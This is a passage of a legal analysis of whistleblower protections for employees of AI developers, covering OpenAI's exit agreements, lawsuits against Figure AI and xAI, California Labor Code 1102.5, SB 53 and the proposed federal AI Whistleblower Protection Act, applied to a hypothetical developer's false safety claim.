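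### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would have violated it, according to Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The equity at stake could be worth millions of dollars, and Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide whether to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million.

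OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* says that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019. Both men had reportedly signed documents that contained it. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company.

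In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked developers to drop exit agreements like OpenAI's, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings if those channels failed. In a passage that Bullock and Arnold quote, the employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

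A second group argued instead that OpenAI had broken existing law. Anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and their lawyers publicized it that July in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The lawyers objected that the agreements had no exception for reports to the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman in August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

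The complaint relied partly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over exit agreements that made employees give up any whistleblower reward. The claims against OpenAI remain allegations. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it would not have helped a former employee who wanted to tell the Commerce Department about a model's cyber abilities.

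California also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent employees from reporting violations of law. But the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that an agreement can deter a potential whistleblower even when a court might not enforce it.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel raised safety concerns while he was still head of product safety at Figure AI, a California startup whose humanoid robots run on the company's own AI system. In November 2025 he sued Figure in federal court in northern California for firing him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His account is unproven, and Figure denies it.

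Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his allegation that the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, then approved his plan for improving safety but told him they disliked written product requirements. A vice president allegedly predicted that staff would ignore Gruendel's safety demands because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

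In July 2025 he tested how hard a robot could hit. He calculated that it struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day he learned he was getting a $10,000 raise. He then messaged Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", received no reply, and urged Edelberg to move people away from the machines. At some point a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash. He also says the company largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop button and removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

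Gruendel's allegation about investors resembles the false test result in the hypothetical case. He had prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors and warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his claim that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed a large funding round. He told the company's leaders that this could look fraudulent. Whether it was fraud would depend on whether its leaders meant to follow the plan when they presented it.

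Figure fired Gruendel on September 2, 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings, and gave a "change in direction" as the reason. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods. His recent raise and the change of explanation both help Gruendel's case, but employers often give a vague reason to avoid an argument, and a jury might accept that Figure did so.

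Gruendel relies entirely on California law, as the French law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). He invokes Labor Code 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, and Labor Code 98.6, which protects complaints about working conditions. Under section 98.6, a court presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. His third claim rests on a judge-made rule against firing people for reasons that violate a fundamental public policy, such as workplace safety. He wants a jury trial and damages, including punitive damages. News outlets had reported no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

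California requires employers to keep their workplaces safe, so Gruendel can name a law that Figure may have broken by letting its staff stand next to a robot that could fracture a skull. An evaluator at the hypothetical developer who fears that outsiders will use a model to attack a hospital cannot rely on workplace-safety law, because the danger is not to the developer's own staff.

Devin Kim's suit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is closer to the hypothetical case. Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in a California state court in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, when he was about to give its leaders a safety presentation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that he had warned that a lack of safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful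 acts by the chatbot, including discrimination, and could help spread weapons of mass destruction.

Kim also claims that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, tried to avoid EU-mandated audits by misrepresenting the figures for one model. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not EU law, so Kim would have to show that he also had an American law in mind, or that his warnings about discrimination were enough.

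### The laws that protect reports of a violation

Most private-sector whistleblowers have no federal protection unless a statute covers their industry or the subject of their report, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Five laws are most relevant to an AI developer's employees.

| | Who is covered | Which recipients count | What the employee must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Public and private employees in California | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation |
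| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. 1514A) | Employees of publicly traded companies and, in some cases, of their contractors | A federal regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reasonable belief that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or breaks SEC rules or federal law on shareholder fraud |
| Dodd-Frank Act (15 U.S.C. 78u-6) | Anyone who reports to the SEC, whether the employer is public or private | The SEC, in writing | Reasonable belief that the information relates to a possible securities violation |
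| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Anyone | A federal law enforcement officer | No separate test of belief, but the information must be truthful and concern a possible federal crime |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Suspicion that someone has violated the law |

Section 1102.5 is the broadest for this purpose because it covers reports of violations of almost any law, civil or criminal. It also protects people whose job is to report problems, such as safety evaluators. The California Supreme Court held in People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's (2023) that a report can be protected even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation. In that case, a bar owner fired a worker and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities after she complained to him that he owed her wages. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could be protected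 for telling an executive that a public statement contradicts results the executive has already read.

The statute's burden of proof also favors employees. An employee must show only that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, that it would have fired the person anyway. In Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022), a paint salesman said he was fired after reporting a supervisor who told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong color so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. The California Supreme Court held that lower courts had to use the statute's test instead of one that was harder for employees to meet.

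The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mostly does not protect employees of private companies. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public is generally not covered until its registration with the SEC takes effect. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. That could in theory include employees of a developer that sells services to a publicly traded bank. But lower courts have been reluctant to protect employees who report a contractor's own misconduct when the public company did not defraud its shareholders.

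At a listed company, the Act can cover a report about security if the employee connects it to fraud or SEC rules. Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, claims that its parent company, Meta, fired him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. He says Meta cited poor performance as a pretext. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reports his allegation that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data.

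The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers larger remedies, including double back pay, but only to employees who report to the SEC. A real-estate company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC before he lost his job. Going by the public accounts of his case, Gruendel would face the same obstacle, because he took his concern about investors to Figure's leaders.

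Section 1513(e) makes it a crime to harm someone, including by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. The maximum sentence is ten years. Employees cannot sue directly under the section, but in DeGuelle v. Camilli (2011) a federal appeals court let a former tax employee of S.C. Johnson use it as part of a racketeering suit. A tip to the FBI would qualify if it concerned a possible federal crime. Telling a CAISI scientist who tests models probably would not, because that scientist does not investigate crimes. Section 1102.5 could still apply, because CAISI is part of a government agency.

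A model's test results may be trade secrets, and a company can sue someone who discloses them. Section 1833(b) gives an employee immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing them in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not prevent the company from firing the employee, and it does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because the employee still had to prove that his purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation.

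### When a mistaken belief is reasonable

To be protected under section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank, an employee must actually believe that the information reveals a violation, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same knowledge. The employee does not have to prove the violation. These laws could therefore protect an employee who reported the hypothetical developer, although Bullock and Arnold reason that the employee might have no legal recourse because the developer may not have broken the law.

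The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in Van Asdale v. International Game Technology (2009). Two lawyers at a slot-machine maker suspected that a company it had merged with had concealed a problem with an important patent. They told their boss that this might have been shareholder fraud, and later lost their jobs. The court let their Sarbanes-Oxley claim go to trial because they did not need to prove that fraud had occurred, or to have cited a particular law when they reported their concern.

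The employee's belief must still concern a kind of violation that the statute covers. Christian Nielsen, an engineer at AECOM, complained that the company was letting an employee mark fire-safety designs as approved without a proper review. After AECOM fired him, he argued that the practice defrauded the company's shareholders. In Nielsen v. AECOM (2014), the Second Circuit rejected the claim because the connection to shareholders was too weak for a reasonable person to see fraud, even if the designs were dangerous.

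Sarbanes-Oxley is a better fit for reports of false test data. In Sylvester v. Parexel (2011), two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported colleagues for falsifying clinical data. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board revived their Sarbanes-Oxley complaint and held that reports of mail or wire fraud need not involve fraud on shareholders. Some courts disagree with that holding. The two cases suggest that an employee of a listed AI developer would have a much stronger claim for reporting a lie about safety than for reporting that a product is unsafe.

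California's statute covers more kinds of violation, but it similarly doesn't protect employees who report conduct they consider bad, or even dangerous, without believing that it broke a law. In Carter v. Escondido Union High School District (2007), a teacher had reported a football coach for recommending a protein drink to a student. A state appeals court threw out a verdict in the teacher's favor because no law prohibited the recommendation.

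Ambiguity in the law can therefore help an employee as well as hurt. An employee's mistaken belief that conduct is illegal is hardest to excuse when courts have already ruled the conduct legal. In Harper v. Blockbuster (1998), a discrimination case, male employees of a video-rental chain had protested a ban on long hair for men. The Eleventh Circuit held that they could not reasonably have thought the ban illegal, because decades of rulings had allowed such policies. No comparable line of rulings approves the release of a dangerous AI model. An employee who thinks such a release breaks a broad statute may be wrong, but the company will have trouble showing that the belief was unreasonable.

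Public enforcement makes it easier for an employee to defend such a belief as reasonable. In his suit against OpenAI, California's attorney general argues that testing agents behind weak barriers is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. A judge may reject both theories, but until then an employer in California would struggle to argue that the belief is unreasonable when the state's chief law enforcement officer shares it. The suit is less useful to an employee who reports the release of a model, because it concerns OpenAI's testing and its assurances to the public.

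Section 1102.5 also covers an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. But in Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019), a state appeals court held that such an employee must show that the activity really would have broken the law, not just that they reasonably believed it would. A communications manager who refuses to publish the false test result could therefore lose protection because of a reasonable mistake about the law, while a colleague who made the same mistake but reported the statement to an agency would still be protected.

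### An employee of the hypothetical developer

Suppose an evaluator works in California for the hypothetical developer, whose shares are not publicly traded. Her team found the cyber danger, and she has read the company's public claim that the model could not carry out a damaging attack. She can report the danger, the false statement or both. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes a separate California provision that also protects some reports of catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken, but the table covers only the laws discussed above.

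| | Only the danger | Only the false statement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a manager | Uncertain, because she must reasonably believe that the release breaks some law | Probably protected by section 1102.5 | Probably protected, but the company may say that it fired her over the danger report |
| To a government agency | Uncertain, and her trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation | Probably protected by section 1102.5, and by Dodd-Frank if she tells the SEC about a lie to investors | Probably protected, and the test results help show that the statement was false |
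| To a journalist | Generally not protected by these laws | Generally not protected by these laws | Generally not protected by these laws |

The UCL's ban on deceptive business statements gives her report of the false statement a firm legal basis. She can compare the published claim with her own team's results. She does not need to know whether a prosecutor could prove wire fraud, and she would probably still be protected if a court later decided that the statement was too vague or that customers did not care about it.

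If she reports only the danger, she needs a reason to think the release itself is unlawful. If the developer's published safety framework bars releasing such a model, she can point to SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Otherwise she might call the release an "unfair" practice under the UCL. But that theory could turn almost any complaint about a dangerous product into a report of lawbreaking, which would make the requirement of a violation nearly meaningless, so a judge might ask her for something more specific.

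Green v. Ralee Engineering (1998) shows how much easier it is for a fired employee to sue in a regulated industry. An aircraft parts inspector said his employer fired him for complaining that it shipped parts that had failed inspection. He had complained only inside the company and cited no particular regulation. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation rules showed that the safety of those parts was a matter of public policy. No equivalent rules set a minimum standard for AI models' safeguards.

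Bullock and Arnold do not specify whether the employee in their example gives an agency only the test results or also mentions the company's public statement. That detail could decide the case. If she mentions the statement, she has plainly disclosed a possible deception. If she sends only the results, her lawyer could argue that anyone who had read the statement would recognize the lie from them, but the company would reply that she reported only a danger.

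Reporting both the danger and the statement has one disadvantage. The company could admit that it fired her over her warnings about the danger, which it found alarmist, and deny that her complaint about the statement played any part. Under section 1102.5, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the protected complaint, which would be hard if she raised both points in the same email.

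If she warns a manager before the company publishes the false result, she is predicting a violation, and the company could argue that the statute covers only past ones. Her position would be stronger if executives had already given investors the false figures. If she reported this to the SEC in writing, Dodd-Frank would add protection that does not depend on state law. Her case would be weaker if she reported to the SEC only a public system card that nobody had used to sell shares.

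Telling a journalist is much riskier for an employee, even if what she says is true. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about problems in how the company checked its financial controls. The Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because the Act covers only reports to listed recipients, and the press is not one of them. Section 1102.5 also omits the press, and section 1833(b) gives no immunity for revealing trade secrets to a reporter. Other rules, such as the federal right of employees to discuss their working conditions, might protect part of what she said, but she could not rely on them.

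If the developer were publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley would add protection for an evaluator who reported its false statement to a manager or a federal regulator. The result might be very different outside California. Texas, for example, has no general statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Its main rule comes from Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck (1985), in which a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to illegally pump a boat's bilges into the water. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue, but only because he claimed that his refusal to commit a crime was the sole reason he was fired. That rule would not protect an evaluator in Austin who merely reported the developer's false statement.

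Bullock and Arnold's concern is well founded for an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous, but overstated for a California employee who reports that the company misrepresented its test results, as the company in their hypothetical does. If that company had released the same model and said nothing about the tests, its employees would have much less to report under these laws.

### The cost of being probably right

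These laws mostly provide compensation after a company has retaliated, so even an employee who would eventually win in court can lose a great deal first. UBS, a Swiss bank, fired Trevor Murray, a research strategist in New York, in February 2012. Murray said that colleagues on the trading side had pressed him to slant research that was supposed to be independent, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him on the question of the employer's intent. The appeals court overturned the verdict again in 2025 because of a different flaw in the jury instructions, so he faced the prospect of a new trial 13 years after he was fired.

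AI employees have particular reasons to fear losing their jobs for reporting lawbreaking. Much of their pay may be in shares they have not yet earned and would lose on leaving. An engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Someone who wants to keep working on the most capable models has only a handful of possible employers, and a court cannot order the others to hire a known whistleblower.

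A lawyer can tell the evaluator that she is probably protected, but cannot predict how a judge will interpret "unfair" or whether a jury will believe the company's account of her performance. She also has to decide whom to report to before she knows which law she will need. If she goes to her manager first, as many companies ask, and is fired the next day, Dodd-Frank does not protect her. If she goes to the SEC first, she may lose a chance to get the problem fixed quickly. She can also lose a good claim by missing a deadline, since Sarbanes-Oxley gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

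The Institute for Law & AI argues that a clearer statute could encourage people to report lawbreaking even if existing law already protects them, because they would be more likely to know about the statute and understand it. That seems right for the evaluator who reports the false statement, since the doctrine of reasonable belief may protect her, but she would need a lawyer to find out that it exists.

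### Silence and concealment

If the evaluator decides that reporting is too risky, she generally commits no crime by saying nothing. American law rarely requires private citizens to report other people's offenses, and knowing about a crime does not make an employee an accomplice to it. There are exceptions for people with a specific legal duty, such as an officer who must certify a listed company's financial reports.

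Courts have long required an affirmative act of concealment, in addition to knowing of a felony and not reporting it, for the federal crime of misprision (18 U.S.C. 4). In United States v. Olson (2017), a case about fraud in obtaining a federal grant for an Alaskan creamery, the Ninth Circuit added that the defendant must have known the offense was serious enough to be a felony. The maximum sentence for misprision is three years.

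If a manager asks the evaluator to delete the logs of the failed test, and she does so to keep them from federal investigators, she may be guilty of destroying records under section 1519. If she rewrites the results so that the sales team can show them to an investor, she may be helping to commit the fraud.

She can also usually decline to answer an investigator's informal questions, but she cannot lie. In Brogan v. United States (1998), federal agents visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers his union represented. He falsely answered "no", and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for making a false statement. An evaluator who falsely tells the FBI that she knows of no failed cyber tests would face the same charge, even if she had played no part in releasing the model or misstating its results.

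## Protection for employees who report danger: California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

California's Labor Code 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a danger only if she reasonably believes that someone has broken the law. A danger-based law instead requires her to reasonably believe that a certain kind of danger exists, so it can protect her even if her employer has done nothing illegal.

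Congress has long used this approach for federal employees, who can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and lost her job. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions does not count. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

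California's SB 53 protects employees at AI companies who report danger, and a bill before Congress would create a similar federal protection. The two set very different thresholds for when a report is protected.

### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An evaluator who tests models for dangerous cyber abilities should qualify, but a sales manager who sees her results probably does not. Section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports a violation of SB 53 or another law. An early draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, as the Institute for Law & AI noted at the time, but the enacted version leaves them out.

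A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for companies. The first option requires no lawbreaking, but the danger must also meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition lists the incidents that qualify and sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, which does not include a fall in share prices.

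The employee rules are broader than the company rules in that they cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including one trained with too little computing power to be a frontier model.

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. "A federal authority" seems broad enough to include CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests models but does not regulate them. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their own incident reports there. An employee who reported a danger only to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection and name a possible violation.

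Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists. The ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief, so an employee with a sincere but unreasonable fear could use the channel and still be unprotected if the company identified her.

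If the company punishes her, she has the same favorable burden of proof as under section 1102.5, and a court can award her attorney's fees if she wins. She can also ask for an injunction early in the case. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, so a fired evaluator might return to work while the case continues.

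### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 as S. 1792. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including a bank or hospital that uses AI. It sets no minimum for the business's computing power or revenue.

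The bill would protect reports on three subjects:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The employee could be wrong about any of these as long as her belief was reasonable. She would not have to predict how many people would die or fit the danger into a listed category.

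Under the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee could report to a manager, a colleague with power to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the "appropriate regulatory official", the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. A report to CAISI is less certain to be protected than under SB 53, because CAISI neither regulates nor enforces the law. An employee would be safer telling a congressional committee.

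An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses. The bill allows at least three years to bring the court case, and up to ten in some circumstances. However, it borrows the Labor Department procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that gives employees only 90 days to complain. An employee who relied on the longer period might miss the deadline for the Labor Department complaint, which has to come first.

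An employee could not waive these rights by contract, and an arbitration agreement could not stop her from suing in court. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its exit agreements left other developers free to write similar ones.

Bullock and Arnold thought in 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single objection blocks that procedure, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). No reports of the bill's passage had appeared by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats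 will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate bill's sponsors include four Democrats, so the change need not hurt its chances.

### Danger-based laws that already cover some AI employees

Illinois and New York also have laws in force that protect employees who report danger. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as the Institute for Law & AI notes. New York's Labor Law 740 has a similar test, based on reasonable belief, and has also covered independent contractors since 2022. An employee there must usually try to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. Neither state requires the danger to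 be as large as the catastrophes SB 53 covers, so an evaluator in a developer's New York office may have better protection for a danger report than one in San Francisco.

Another federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, could also apply. It protects employees of government contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the hypothetical developer sells its model to a federal agency, an evaluator who reports the cyber danger to a member of Congress or an inspector general could invoke this law. The company would probably argue that the danger has to concern the government's contract, but that argument would be weaker if the agency was using the model the evaluator reported.

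Congress could also take protection away. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of H.R. 3460, released a draft package that would override, for at least three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of his coauthor, Lori Trahan, says it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the draft would also override SB 53's ban on retaliation, which regulates how a company treats its staff rather than how it builds models. But SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and if Congress removed the duties SB 53 places on companies, employees could no longer report violations of them.

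### Three reports about the hypothetical developer

The table compares the three thresholds for a California evaluator who reports to a permitted recipient but doesn't mention the company's false public statement.

| | Violation of law (section 1102.5) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Substantial and specific danger (the federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested, severe cyber danger | Uncertain | Uncertain, because the predicted damage is too small unless many people would be hurt | Probably protected if the company's response looks inadequate |
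| A speculative fear about a future model | Not protected | Almost certainly not protected | Probably not protected |
| A breach of company safety policy that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected unless the breach creates a catastrophic risk | Not protected unless the breach leaves a serious danger |

The damage her colleagues predicted is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so her report would depend on the injuries that crippled infrastructure might cause. She could reasonably believe that a long power cut would seriously injure more than 50 people, and she would not have to prove it, as the attorney general would in a suit over the false result. She would also need reason to think that the model could carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The evaluation supports this, because it found that the model could both plan and execute attacks. If a hacker had to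 direct every stage, her report would fall outside the list.

The same report fits the federal bill much better. The danger is serious, her team has tested it, and the company is about to release the model. Her problem would be the requirement that the company failed "to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative and a research group, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete those words. They say no other federal whistleblower law uses them, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also say an employee would have to establish that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. That somewhat overstates her burden, because she would only need to reasonably believe both. On the facts Bullock and Arnold describe, she could point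 out that employees thought users could easily get around the safeguards.

The wording creates a worse problem for early warnings. If the employee tells her manager on the day of the test, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. A manager who fired her that afternoon could argue that she had reported only a danger, not a failure to respond to it. She would be safer waiting to see what the company did, but a safety law should encourage her to report early.

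The second report might come from an engineer who thinks AI is improving quickly and fears that next year's model will help terrorists design a virus. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Because the bill uses the word "may", it allows for dangers that have not yet caused harm, but the danger must still be specific. The engineer's report would be stronger if a half-trained version of the model had already given expert help in tests, or if the company had published the same forecast. OpenAI, for example, said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An engineer who repeated such a warning would have good evidence of a danger, but he would still have to explain what was wrong with the company's response.

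Excluding speculation can leave warnings unprotected before a company trains a model, when it can most easily change its plans. But protecting every forecast would also protect ordinary disagreements about research strategy, and an agency would have trouble finding the urgent reports among them.

In the third hypothetical report, a manager gives outside testers three days with a new model, although internal policy gives them two weeks. No law requires the two weeks and the testers find nothing alarming, so none of the three thresholds covers the report. If a large developer had put the two-week rule in its published safety framework, however, breaking it would violate SB 53, and Section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the violation to a permitted recipient. The federal bill still would not, because it covers only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding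 state AI laws to the bill, since states are passing them faster than Congress. Even without that change, an employee could rely on the bill if the company had told customers that testers always got two weeks, because that claim might be deceptive under the FTC Act.

A legislature could protect only reports that a company had broken its own safety policy. Employees would then have a clear document to compare with the company's conduct, but companies would have a reason to promise little, and reports of dangers the policy had failed to anticipate would go unprotected. If the hypothetical developer had no policy on cyberattacks, for example, the law would not protect evaluators who reported that its model could help carry them out.

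### The case for protection and the objections

Bullock and Arnold mainly argue that lawmakers cannot forbid a danger they do not know about, and that the people who build a model are often the only ones who understand its risks. Protecting them places little burden on a careful company, which does not have to delay a release or adopt any safety practice. As evidence that insiders provide useful information, they cite the more than $2.2 billion that the SEC has awarded to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is imperfect because the federal AI bill offers no reward, and employees may be less willing to risk their careers without one.

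A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A danger to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could be a substantial and specific danger under the federal bill.

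The most serious objection concerns trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. A public account of a dangerous capability could also help criminals reproduce it. Both measures address these risks by protecting only reports made to certain recipients, which do not include the press. California also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The federal bill has no such rules, and a member of Congress who received a report could read it aloud on the House floor.

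Employees also face a trade-secret risk. Federal law gives them immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. If an evaluator sent the government test results showing a danger that broke no law, she might not have that immunity, and the company could sue her. The company could also argue that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act didn't protect her, because the bill covers only a "lawful act" and her disclosure was unlawful. A court might well reject that argument on the ground that Congress could not have meant to protect reports of danger while leaving employees open to suits for making them. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of the dangers the bill covers.

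Critics could also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a company to know which reports are protected. SB 53 looks more precise, but an employee has to estimate the casualties of an attack that has not happened, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree on whether it would injure 40 people or 60. There are at least decades of rulings on the federal phrase in cases involving government employees, though not on the word "appropriately."

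An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to protect himself. Neither measure requires a good motive, but he would need a reasonable basis for his claim, and the company could still fire him for unrelated reasons. It would need clear and convincing evidence of those reasons, though, and some managers will keep a bad employee to avoid the lawsuit. Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume retaliation if the company acted against an employee within 90 days of a report, which would give managers more reason to keep bad employees. The presumption would also help honest employees whose managers were careful not to write down their motives.

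### Outside evaluators, the press and exit agreements

Many people who test AI models do not work for the company that built them. The federal bill would cover an independent contractor whom the developer paid directly, but it would not protect the staff of a separate testing organization from retaliation by the developer. Gitau and colleagues note that these testers may see a developer publish only its favorable results. The bill would forbid a tester's employer to fire her for reporting this to Congress, but it would not stop the developer from ending the organization's access to its models, which could also put her out of work. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

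They also want to protect employees who go public after official channels have failed, or when a danger is serious and imminent. They call this unprecedented in the US, but federal employees already have some protection of this kind. Chambers had spoken to a newspaper, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to save hotel costs by removing marshals from long-distance flights. An AI evaluator's warning would raise a harder problem if it included a method for getting around the model's safeguards. A law could protect the warning without protecting publication of the method.

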